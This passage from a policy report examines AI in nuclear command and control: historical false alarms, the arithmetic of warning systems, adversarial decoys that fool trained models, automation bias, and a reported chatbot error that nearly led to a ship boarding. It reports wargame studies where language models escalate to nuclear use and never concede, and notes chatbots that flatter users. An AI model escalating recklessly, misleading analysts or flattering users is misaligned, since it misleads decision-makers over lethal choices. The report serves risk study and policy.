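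Britain and France have the least reason to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Britain keeps one missile submarine at sea at all times, and France also relies mainly on submarines. If an enemy could find and sink the submarine on patrol, a computer in London or Paris couldn't launch its missiles. Either country would gain more from spending money on another submarine or better communications than on a launch computer.

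To Russia and China, the United States looks like the least trustworthy state. Russia warned in May 2026 that Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, posed a "clear threat" to stability, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026). The argument is that a shield too weak to stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The United States also withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. China, which has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, has long complained that Washington refuses to make the same promise.

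None of these complaints is that the United States plans to let a machine decide. They are also not impartial. The United States accused Russia of breaking the intermediate-range treaty before leaving it. But a Russian or Chinese planner who thinks the United States wants to be able to strike first will take little comfort from a promise that a human would order the strike. The more that planner fears a disarming attack, the more attractive an automatic response looks. American policy can therefore affect how likely other states are to automate, even if the United States keeps its pledge.

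### Would one defector draw others after it?

No published expert forecast appears to give odds that a particular state will automate nuclear launch, or a date by which it might. The existing analysis is more general. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* lists delegated launch authority as one of several such pathways. According to a piece in War on the Rocks, most leaders are unlikely to delegate that authority. Even so, one state could do it, and it is unclear whether others would follow.

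The only precedent suggests restraint. Blair described Perimeter in print in 1993, and the United States has built no equivalent in the three decades since. But the Cold War had ended by then, Perimeter probably had a human crew, and American commanders had other ways to retaliate if the president died. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a government would respond to a fully automatic system during a crisis.

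A rival would often gain little by copying an automatic launch system. A system that retaliates only after nuclear explosions endangers the rival mainly if the rival attacks or the system malfunctions, and building a second system would not protect against either. If North Korea had such a trigger, the sensible response for South Korea and the United States would be to avoid conventional attacks that might set it off, which is the effect North Korea wants its law to have. A system that launched on warning would be more alarming, because a sensor error could set it off in peacetime. But a rival that installed one too would add another source of false alarms, and each system could react to the other's launch.

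Governments do not always respond so calmly, and automation in conventional war may frighten them more than an automated nuclear trigger would. In NTI's *Risky Business*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warns that forces fighting at machine speed could lose a war quickly as well as win it. He suggests that fear of sudden defeat could lead the leaders of nuclear-armed states to automate a first strike. Several states could do this at about the same time because they had all adopted faster conventional weapons, even if none had copied another's nuclear command system.

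The damage to the pledge would also depend on which state adopted an automatic system. Other governments already expect little restraint from North Korea, so they could condemn a system there and keep their own promises. An American system would do much more damage, because the United States did the most to spread the pledge and other governments could cite its example. Russia has already said it would test nuclear weapons if the United States did. A Chinese system would put pressure on India, and an Indian one on Pakistan, though before following, each government would have to decide that automation helped more than hidden or mobile missiles.

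Rivals respond to what they believe a state has built, so a mistaken report could provoke a reaction to a system that did not exist, and a secret system would draw no imitators until someone exposed it. In May 2026, for example, headlines led readers to think that North Korea had just written an automatic strike into its constitution. An intelligence service could check the text within days, but would find it much harder to learn whether the officers in the older law's "operation plan" were still part of the process.

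## What errors would an automated launch system make?

An automated launch system could fire when nobody had attacked, or fail to fire after a real attack. If it launched on warning, false alarms would be the greater danger, because they have happened repeatedly, whereas no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack. Machine learning could prevent some false alarms, but it would also introduce errors that are harder to test for. In simulated crises, language models have used nuclear weapons in almost none to nearly all of the trials, depending on how researchers set up the simulation.

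### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Most accounts blame a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure.

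According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the alarm lasted about six minutes, until officers concluded that satellite data had not confirmed an attack. The radars were not detecting one either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers were sceptical from the start. Notes from the time, published in 2020, cast doubt on whether Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received any warning that night, although in a well-known story he was a minute away from phoning the president when the all-clear came.

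Early on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. SAC ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a count of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the lines were working. A failing 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm by replacing some of the zeros with twos.

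NORAD found within about three minutes that its sensors showed no attack, but the alert lasted half an hour. About 24 minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a higher level, which sent a command aircraft into the air over the Pacific. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, traces three alarms to the same component: a six-second one on 28 May, the long one on 3 June and another on 6 June. Engineers had changed the software to catch a repeat, but it did not immediately identify the error on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

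On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. After about five minutes, before radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, Petrov reported a false alarm. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to launch a counterattack because of a "funny feeling" in his gut. He was deciding what to tell his superiors. The reasons he later gave included that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system.

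On 25 January 1995, Russian radar tracked a rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To the radar crew, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was heading out to sea. Specialists disagree about how seriously the Russian command took the threat.

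### What stopped them?

In 1979 and 1980, officers identified the false alarms mainly by comparing the computer's warning with data from the satellites and radars, which a program could also do. An automatic launch system connected directly to several sensors would not have launched missiles on either occasion, but one that relied on NORAD's processed missile count could have.

This check would not have been enough in 1983, because the satellite data themselves were wrong. A cautious program could have waited several minutes for radar. Petrov did not have to wait, because he reasoned that a sensible enemy would not attack with only a handful of missiles. His reasoning was good but not foolproof. The attack the Kremlin feared most that year was a first strike with a handful of missiles aimed at the leadership. If a designer wrote Petrov's rule into a launch system and the enemy learned of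 it, the enemy would know how small an attack had to be to escape a response.

The object detected in 1995 was a real rocket, so more sensors would only have confirmed that it was in flight. The officers needed to know where it was going and why. Its course became clear with time, and they would have known its purpose if someone had passed on the Norwegian letter.

Human judgement looks unreliable in some of these cases. On 3 June 1980, officers raised the level of an alert they had good reason to think was false, and three days later SAC reacted to the same fault. After these alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Historians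 can study these alarms because none led to a launch, and this selection means the cases cannot show how often officers would make the right decision.

None of the four alarms would have triggered Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions, but a system of that kind would make other errors. If a terrorist bomb or an accident with a nuclear weapon destroyed the centre of Moscow, sensors would register an explosion and communications with the leadership would fail, even though no state had attacked. A crew might wonder who was responsible, but a fully automatic version would need only those two signals to launch.

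### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the sensors detect 99% of attacks, and they raise a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensors would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. So only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be real. The general formula is

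chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the daily chance of an attack, d the share of attacks detected and f the daily chance of a false alarm. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows p. But a false alarm on one day in 100,000 means one every 274 years, which is far better than the American record in 1979 and 1980. At one false alarm a year, only about one alarm in 2,800 would be real.

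The system could use a second sensor, just as good as the first, and launch only if both report an attack. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days (1/100,000 × 1/100,000), and an alarm from the pair will be real 99.99% of the time. But the pair will miss about 2% of real attacks instead of 1%.

The gain depends almost entirely on independence, as the table shows. "Shared" false alarms are those in which one cause sets off both sensors.

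| Set-up | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 1 day in 1 million | 50% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 1 day in 10 billion | 99.99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | About 1 day in 10 million | 91% |
| Two sensors, 10% shared | About 1 day in 1 million | 49% |

If a tenth of one sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms by at most a factor of ten. American warning teams combine satellites with radars, which helps to avoid shared causes because sunlight on clouds can trigger a satellite alarm but does not produce a radar echo. But the data from both pass through computers, which can introduce a shared error. In 1979, the same simulated attack appeared at three command centres at once, so their agreement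 was not evidence that it was real. A harmless rocket like the one in 1995 can also set off both kinds of sensor, however independent they are.

In a crisis, however, if the daily chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000, 99% of alarms will be real even with one sensor. This favours systems like Perimeter, which leaders would switch on only in a crisis. But a program cannot work out the chance of an attack from radar data, so someone has to supply the figure, and a frightened government may set it too high. False alarms may also become more common when both sides are moving forces and testing communications.

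The risk also depends on how long the system stays on. With the first set of numbers, a system that launched on every alarm would have about a 10% chance of starting a war by mistake over 30 years. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance would be 0.03%, if the crisis did not make false alarms more frequent.

### What machine learning adds

A machine-learning model finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Warning systems have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so a model could learn to recognise a rocket. But no recordings of a nuclear missile attack exist, so it would have to learn what one looks like from simulations and exercises, which reflect their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

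Testing is just as hard. To be 95% confident that a system raised false alarms on no more than one day in 100,000, engineers would need to run it for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm. They could run simulated days much faster, but simulations would leave out whatever nobody had thought of. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. Older systems also fail on inputs their designers did not expect, but a trained model adds to the difficulty because it may classify something unfamiliar with great confidence.

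*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) discusses several failures, including language models that make up facts and vision models that detect objects that are not there. It also warns that an enemy could hack the system. An attacker might not need to break into a system that uses a trained model, because small, deliberate changes to an image can make the model misclassify it. An enemy could therefore design decoys that look like missiles to the software, or missiles that look like harmless objects. A third country could also fake an attack to start a war between two others.

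Errors are harder to correct when engineers cannot see how a system produced its output. In 1980, engineers traced the false numbers to one component, although Brown told Carter they could not make the suspect chip fail again. If a large model classified incoming data as an attack, its engineers might not be able to tell which part of the data had caused that result, let alone within the few minutes available.

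Saltini and Pan propose borrowing a method from the regulation of nuclear power stations, the event tree. This is a diagram that starts with an error and gives the chance that each safeguard fails to catch it. Saltini and Pan suggest aiming for fewer than one accidental launch in 10 million years. Suppose software falsely reports an attack once a year, backup systems miss one in 100 of these errors, and human operators miss one in 100 of those that get past the backups. The risk is then one launch in 10,000 years, a thousand times the target. Without the operators, it is one in 100 years. The backups alone would meet the target only if they missed fewer than one error in 10 million.

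The method shows how much each safeguard lowers the risk. But multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and an operator who trusts the software too much may fail when it does. Saltini and Pan accept that risk assessment deals poorly with human and organisational failings, and that countries may be unable to measure these risks with any confidence.

### Could better software prevent false alarms?

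Crude technology has caused some false alarms, which better software could help prevent. The software Agahi describes uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or check the data for signs of a faulty sensor. Software would not get tired or frightened, and it might well have recognised the sunlit clouds of 1983 if engineers had trained it on enough similar images.

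Ordinary engineering can prevent some errors as well. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD set up a separate testing site and added checks on its messages, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The GAO's later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false events had still not stopped.

Reducing false alarms is a good reason to use AI in early warning but a weak reason to let it launch weapons, because fewer false alarms would help a human decision-maker as much as an automatic system. Even a tenfold cut would leave half of all alarms false, as the table shows. Agahi also points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that the software may lack. In 1995 the best evidence was a diplomatic notice, which better radar processing would not have supplied.

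Humans err too, but a program that made fewer mistakes than officers on known kinds of false alarm could still be worse on a new one. Officers can make a mistake at one stage and correct it at the next, as SAC did when it had crews start their engines and then shut them down, whereas no one can correct an automatic launch once the missiles have gone.

### When language models play at nuclear war

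Researchers have begun testing how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis by having large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, play national leaders or their advisers. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but rarely launched nuclear attacks.

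Nuclear use was far more common when *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of all-out nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

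Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. The other two resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by randomly replacing some actions with more aggressive ones. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of these accidents across the 21 games and objects that they could only escalate the conflict. It also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. The games averaged about 16 turns, so each gave many chances for at least one such action.

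The scoring probably encouraged escalation too, because the player who took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. The 95% figure therefore describes how three models played one game with particular rules. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release from Payne's university, King's College London, applies the figure to nuclear threats, but the paper also gives it for actual use.

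Later studies changed the test and got very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models for a single move against an opponent without nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about crises involving real countries. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) let models describe their moves freely in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states.

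| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | 95% of games | Rules favoured escalation; accidents only made it worse |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | 0% to 100% of runs | No retaliation possible; prompt told models to win |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Under 2% of answers on escalation | Fixed options; no human answers for comparison |
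| League and Dawson | Not named | Three versions, a few runs each | Only after one side received an explicit goal | Too few runs to identify the cause |

Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers on escalation, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. When the researchers asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

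Touchent found that details with no strategic importance could change whether a model launched. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

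Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the cause is the training texts, because books on nuclear strategy contain far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, and a model cannot learn from the doubts they express in private. League and Dawson suggest that the game matters more. Their models found a way out of the crisis twice, the second time after one side had received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. Both explanations could be right, and League and Dawson admit that they ran too few games to separate them.

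These percentages do not estimate how often an automated launch system would fail, and a simple trigger like Perimeter's would not use a language model. The games mainly test what a model does after being told that a crisis is under way, but in the four historical alarms the hard question was whether an attack was happening. Most of the scenarios also have no agreed right answer, so a nuclear choice is not necessarily an error.

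The results are more relevant to a machine that would decide for itself whether to launch. An engineer could not give a meaningful failure rate for a system whose answer changed when someone repeated the question or added a sentence about which language to reason in. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is also a concern, because a real warning always comes with a deadline. A closer test would give models raw sensor data from false alarms and count how often they reported an attack. But researchers would have to invent new alarms, because the training data of any model trained on the internet probably includes accounts of Petrov.

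## Can humans keep the final say and still not really decide?

A president can have sole authority to order a nuclear strike and still do little more than approve software's conclusion. Several specialists now consider this a greater danger than a machine with launch authority. The best real example comes from outside nuclear command: in 2026, a false intelligence report produced with a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Experiments also show that people sometimes abandon a correct answer because of a computer's bad advice, though military cadets seem less prone to this than civilians. No public evidence shows that AI has yet shaped a decision about using nuclear weapons.

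### Shanahan's argument

Jack Shanahan, the retired lieutenant general who doubted in 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He promoted AI throughout the armed forces, but Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) quotes him calling nuclear command the "one area where I pause".

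In his 2025 article, Shanahan described automated launch authority as a grave risk, but one that governments understand well and can ban fairly easily. He worried more about AI in the systems that inform a launch decision. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control (NC2) into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. A rule that a human must decide protects only one of these functions directly. AI could be added at many more points in NC3, the means of carrying out all five. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks also feed into them.

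Shanahan fears that an error could pass from one model to the next and grow. A language model that staff use for routine analysis could influence an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could behave in ways nobody predicted.

A year later, Shanahan (2026) put the point more strongly in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, saying that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping "what commanders believe to be true". He said that advanced models increase automation bias and also bring something "more insidious", "epistemic capture". The term seems to describe leaders who depend on AI for their whole understanding of a crisis. An officer with automation bias trusts the computer over a radar screen that contradicts it, but under epistemic capture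 the officer would have no such screen, or one that displayed the same software's output.

Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. This could make epistemic capture more likely, because an overloaded leader needs a summary and software can write one quickly.

Staff officers have always chosen what a president sees, and Blair described American procedures as steering presidents towards prepared plans long before chatbots existed. Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But a president can ask a staff officer how sure he is and what he left out, whereas a large model can answer the same questions fluently without accurately explaining how it reached its conclusion.

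### One alert, step by step

Suppose that some years from now, during a crisis with Russia, satellites detect a hot plume over the Atlantic. No state has said it uses AI for the whole sequence below, though companies are building software for parts of it.

Software first merges the satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single track, a step known as sensor fusion. Suppose the satellite data strongly suggest a missile but one radar detects nothing. The merged display might show only "probable missile, 85%", so the warning team wouldn't see that the sensors disagreed.

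The team then has until about the fourth minute to report no, medium or high confidence, and the software suggests "high". An officer can agree without explaining why, but one who disagrees has only seconds to find reasons to doubt a system that may have been right in every exercise. Calling the radar site helps only if someone there is looking at the radar's own data rather than the merged display.

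Next, a model matches the apparent attack to prewritten plans and ranks them. Kimball warns that leaders could receive a menu of countermoves "devised by algorithms." The ranking depends on assumptions about what the enemy wants, which the menu may not show. The menu may also leave out the option to wait, and the adviser who would have suggested it may not have joined the call in time.

In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to choose. The head of Strategic Command reports high confidence. That assessment came from the warning team, which got it from the software, so the several people who seem to agree are all relying on one source. The president is free to refuse, but the briefing gives him no reason to.

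People have approved every step, so a government could describe the process as human control. But the process loses the most human judgement at the beginning, when the software hides the disagreement between the sensors, because nobody later in the sequence can discover that disagreement without going back to the original data.

### The report on the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how a similar process went wrong. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

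According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, a Special Operations Command analyst had given a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with secret signals intelligence and open-source material. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

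The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* says the analyst put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the main claim. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

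The story rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the error could have led to human extinction, but this assumes that a boarding would have led to a war and the war to a nuclear exchange. His observation that the incident happened "under direct human supervision" is better supported. People also caught the error, which is evidence that human checks can work. But a ship moves slowly enough for officials to look again, and they may not have time to do that with a missile.

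### Do people defer to machines?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. The 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

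Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The 16% estimate is the least certain because very few participants had that much knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while people who know more understand AI's limits. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

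In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236, in 2025 | 702, in 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
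| Changed their answer, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the ratio between the two groups is similar. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. There were only two possible answers, so in each of those trials the participant had been right before taking the advice.

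Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately than the civilians did, and that military education may be the reason. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the civilians hardly did. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice score was close to chance, and people who are unsure of their own answer have good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn had found that participants who did better in practice switched less. Skill at recognising aircraft could therefore explain part of the difference, and the study cannot separate it from training in AI.

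Neither experiment closely resembles a nuclear alert. The participants faced no danger and had no superior waiting for an answer. They also knew that the adviser might be unreliable, whereas a warning system might have worked well for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving warning software could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

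Chatbots may add to the problem by agreeing with their users. Defense One (2026) reports on a Princeton study in which ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who already suspected a ship might become more certain after talking to a chatbot.

### What AI already does around nuclear forces

US Strategic Command has become more open about using AI. Its commander, General Cotton, said in October 2024 that advanced AI gives a "decision advantage", according to Kimball. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. His successor, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. In these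 statements, neither commander identified the data or said whether the results reach the people who assess an attack.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said work continued on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This may be consistent with Correll's statement, since Strategic Command could use AI heavily for analysis while the Pentagon as a whole gives nuclear projects low priority. It also does little to ease Shanahan's concern, because he expects AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly through intelligence analysis.

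Maven, an American system that combines data and identifies targets, shows how quickly conventional warfare has changed. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 soldiers using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A team that small has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

Much of the other American work is further from a launch decision. Saalman lists signs of AI in maintenance, equipment diagnostics and the management of the warhead stockpile. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reports $115 million for speeding up "nuclear national security missions" with AI, a phrase broad enough to cover warhead research. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the more alarming claim, based on contracts and officers' statements, that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to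 predict an enemy launch and disable the weapons beforehand. If so, a leader might have to act on a forecast, before there was a launch for radar to confirm. Contracts, though, show more clearly what the military is paying for than what it has put into service.

The evidence on China is less direct. Saalman's reports of AI in radars, early-warning platforms and DF-26 missile guidance come mostly from technical journals, the media and industry publications. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judges that China's military is probably using language models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for intelligence work. That judgment is based partly on a contractor's claims and does not concern nuclear forces. There is no comparably solid public evidence of AI in Russia's nuclear command.

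### Networks that serve two kinds of war

Some satellites, radars and command posts support both conventional and nuclear operations. Specialists call the resulting danger "entanglement". An attacker who jams a satellite link to stop conventional missiles might also cut off part of the victim's nuclear warning. The victim could not easily tell whether this was a side effect or the first step of a nuclear attack.

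China's missile force has both conventional and nuclear missions. According to an American study that Saalman cites, a nuclear launch order would probably go from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign command. But data from early-warning sensors would go to joint command posts in each theatre. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong military reasons to attack those posts. Chinese leaders could then lose some of their warning data when they most feared a nuclear strike.

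Kimball says the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. He warns that misconfigured software, written mainly for conventional operations, could lead to accidental nuclear use. The coded locks on American weapons make that unlikely unless the software can also reach the codes. A misread cyberattack seems the more plausible danger, because it only requires frightened people to draw the wrong conclusion.

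Armed forces have a reason to connect more of these networks, because AI fusion software generally works better with more data. But each added source can also introduce errors into the information used for nuclear decisions. An enemy who could not break into a missile-warning network might plant false records in a less protected intelligence database that feeds the same display. Shanahan also expects adversaries to use faked audio or video of political and military leaders.

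Integration has benefits too. A president who sees conventional and nuclear options together may be more likely to choose a conventional one, and extra communication links make it harder to cut leaders off. A government could keep much of the benefit by letting nuclear commanders see conventional data with the source of each item marked.

### Can software give leaders more time?

Supporters of decision support argue that better information makes a mistaken launch less likely. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for NTI, list "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities new technology offers. Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* responds to Shanahan's warnings by arguing for restricted use. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, argues that better reconnaissance helps most when rival governments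 distrust each other, because it reduces how much each has to guess about the other's intentions.

Their strongest argument is that software could give the president more time to decide. If it cut three minutes from assessing the warning and connecting the call, the president would have about ten minutes instead of seven, and could use the extra time to wait for radar data or call Moscow.

People also make mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A president who distrusted all software could likewise reject a correct report that no attack was under way.

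But faster analysis gives a leader more time only if the procedure lets the leader use the saved minutes to decide. Cotton's stated aim was to accelerate decisions, and a military that can decide faster may come to expect its leader to do so. Rivals who fear a faster opponent may speed up too. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that Pakistani, Dutch and Chinese military officials warned at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, that AI was speeding up battlefield decisions beyond people's ability to evaluate them. The case for decision support is therefore stronger for software that finds faulty sensors or retrieves evidence than for software that recommends a strike.

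### What would make approval meaningful?

A president's approval prevents mistaken nuclear launches only if he is more likely to refuse a false alert than a real one. A president who would approve a launch on 95% of real alerts and 94% of false ones has the final say but stops only 6% of the mistaken launches. Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara gives the usual official reassurance in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that a human, the president, will always decide whether to use the weapon, but this doesn't establish that the president would stop a mistaken launch.

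To tell the two apart, the president needs enough time to question the main evidence and hear an answer. How much time the president has depends more on a country's forces, such as submarines that can retaliate later, than on its software.

The evidence also has to be independent of the software that raised the alarm. A radar operator reading unprocessed data over the phone would meet that condition, but a second display fed by the same fusion program would not. Leaders would need to know which parts of a briefing AI had produced. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any generative AI behind assessments that support nuclear options. Such a disclosure on the report about the Chinese ship might have prompted someone to check the report before the aircraft took off.

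The president already has legal authority to refuse, but people earlier in the process need to be able to refuse in practice. A warning officer should be able to report "no confidence" without first proving the software wrong, and any list of options should include waiting. Otherwise the president may decide in the tenth minute without ever hearing that an officer had doubts in the fourth.

Training would have to include the software's failures, because people may grow careless with a system that is nearly always right. Exercises should sometimes feed it a convincing false attack without telling the crew. Officers can practise this many times, but presidents usually do not take part in such exercises. A short briefing on AI might make a president more likely to follow the software, because in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people with a little knowledge of AI followed its advice most often.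 The person with the final say could then be the least prepared to question the software's output.

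## Could a promise of human control be checked?

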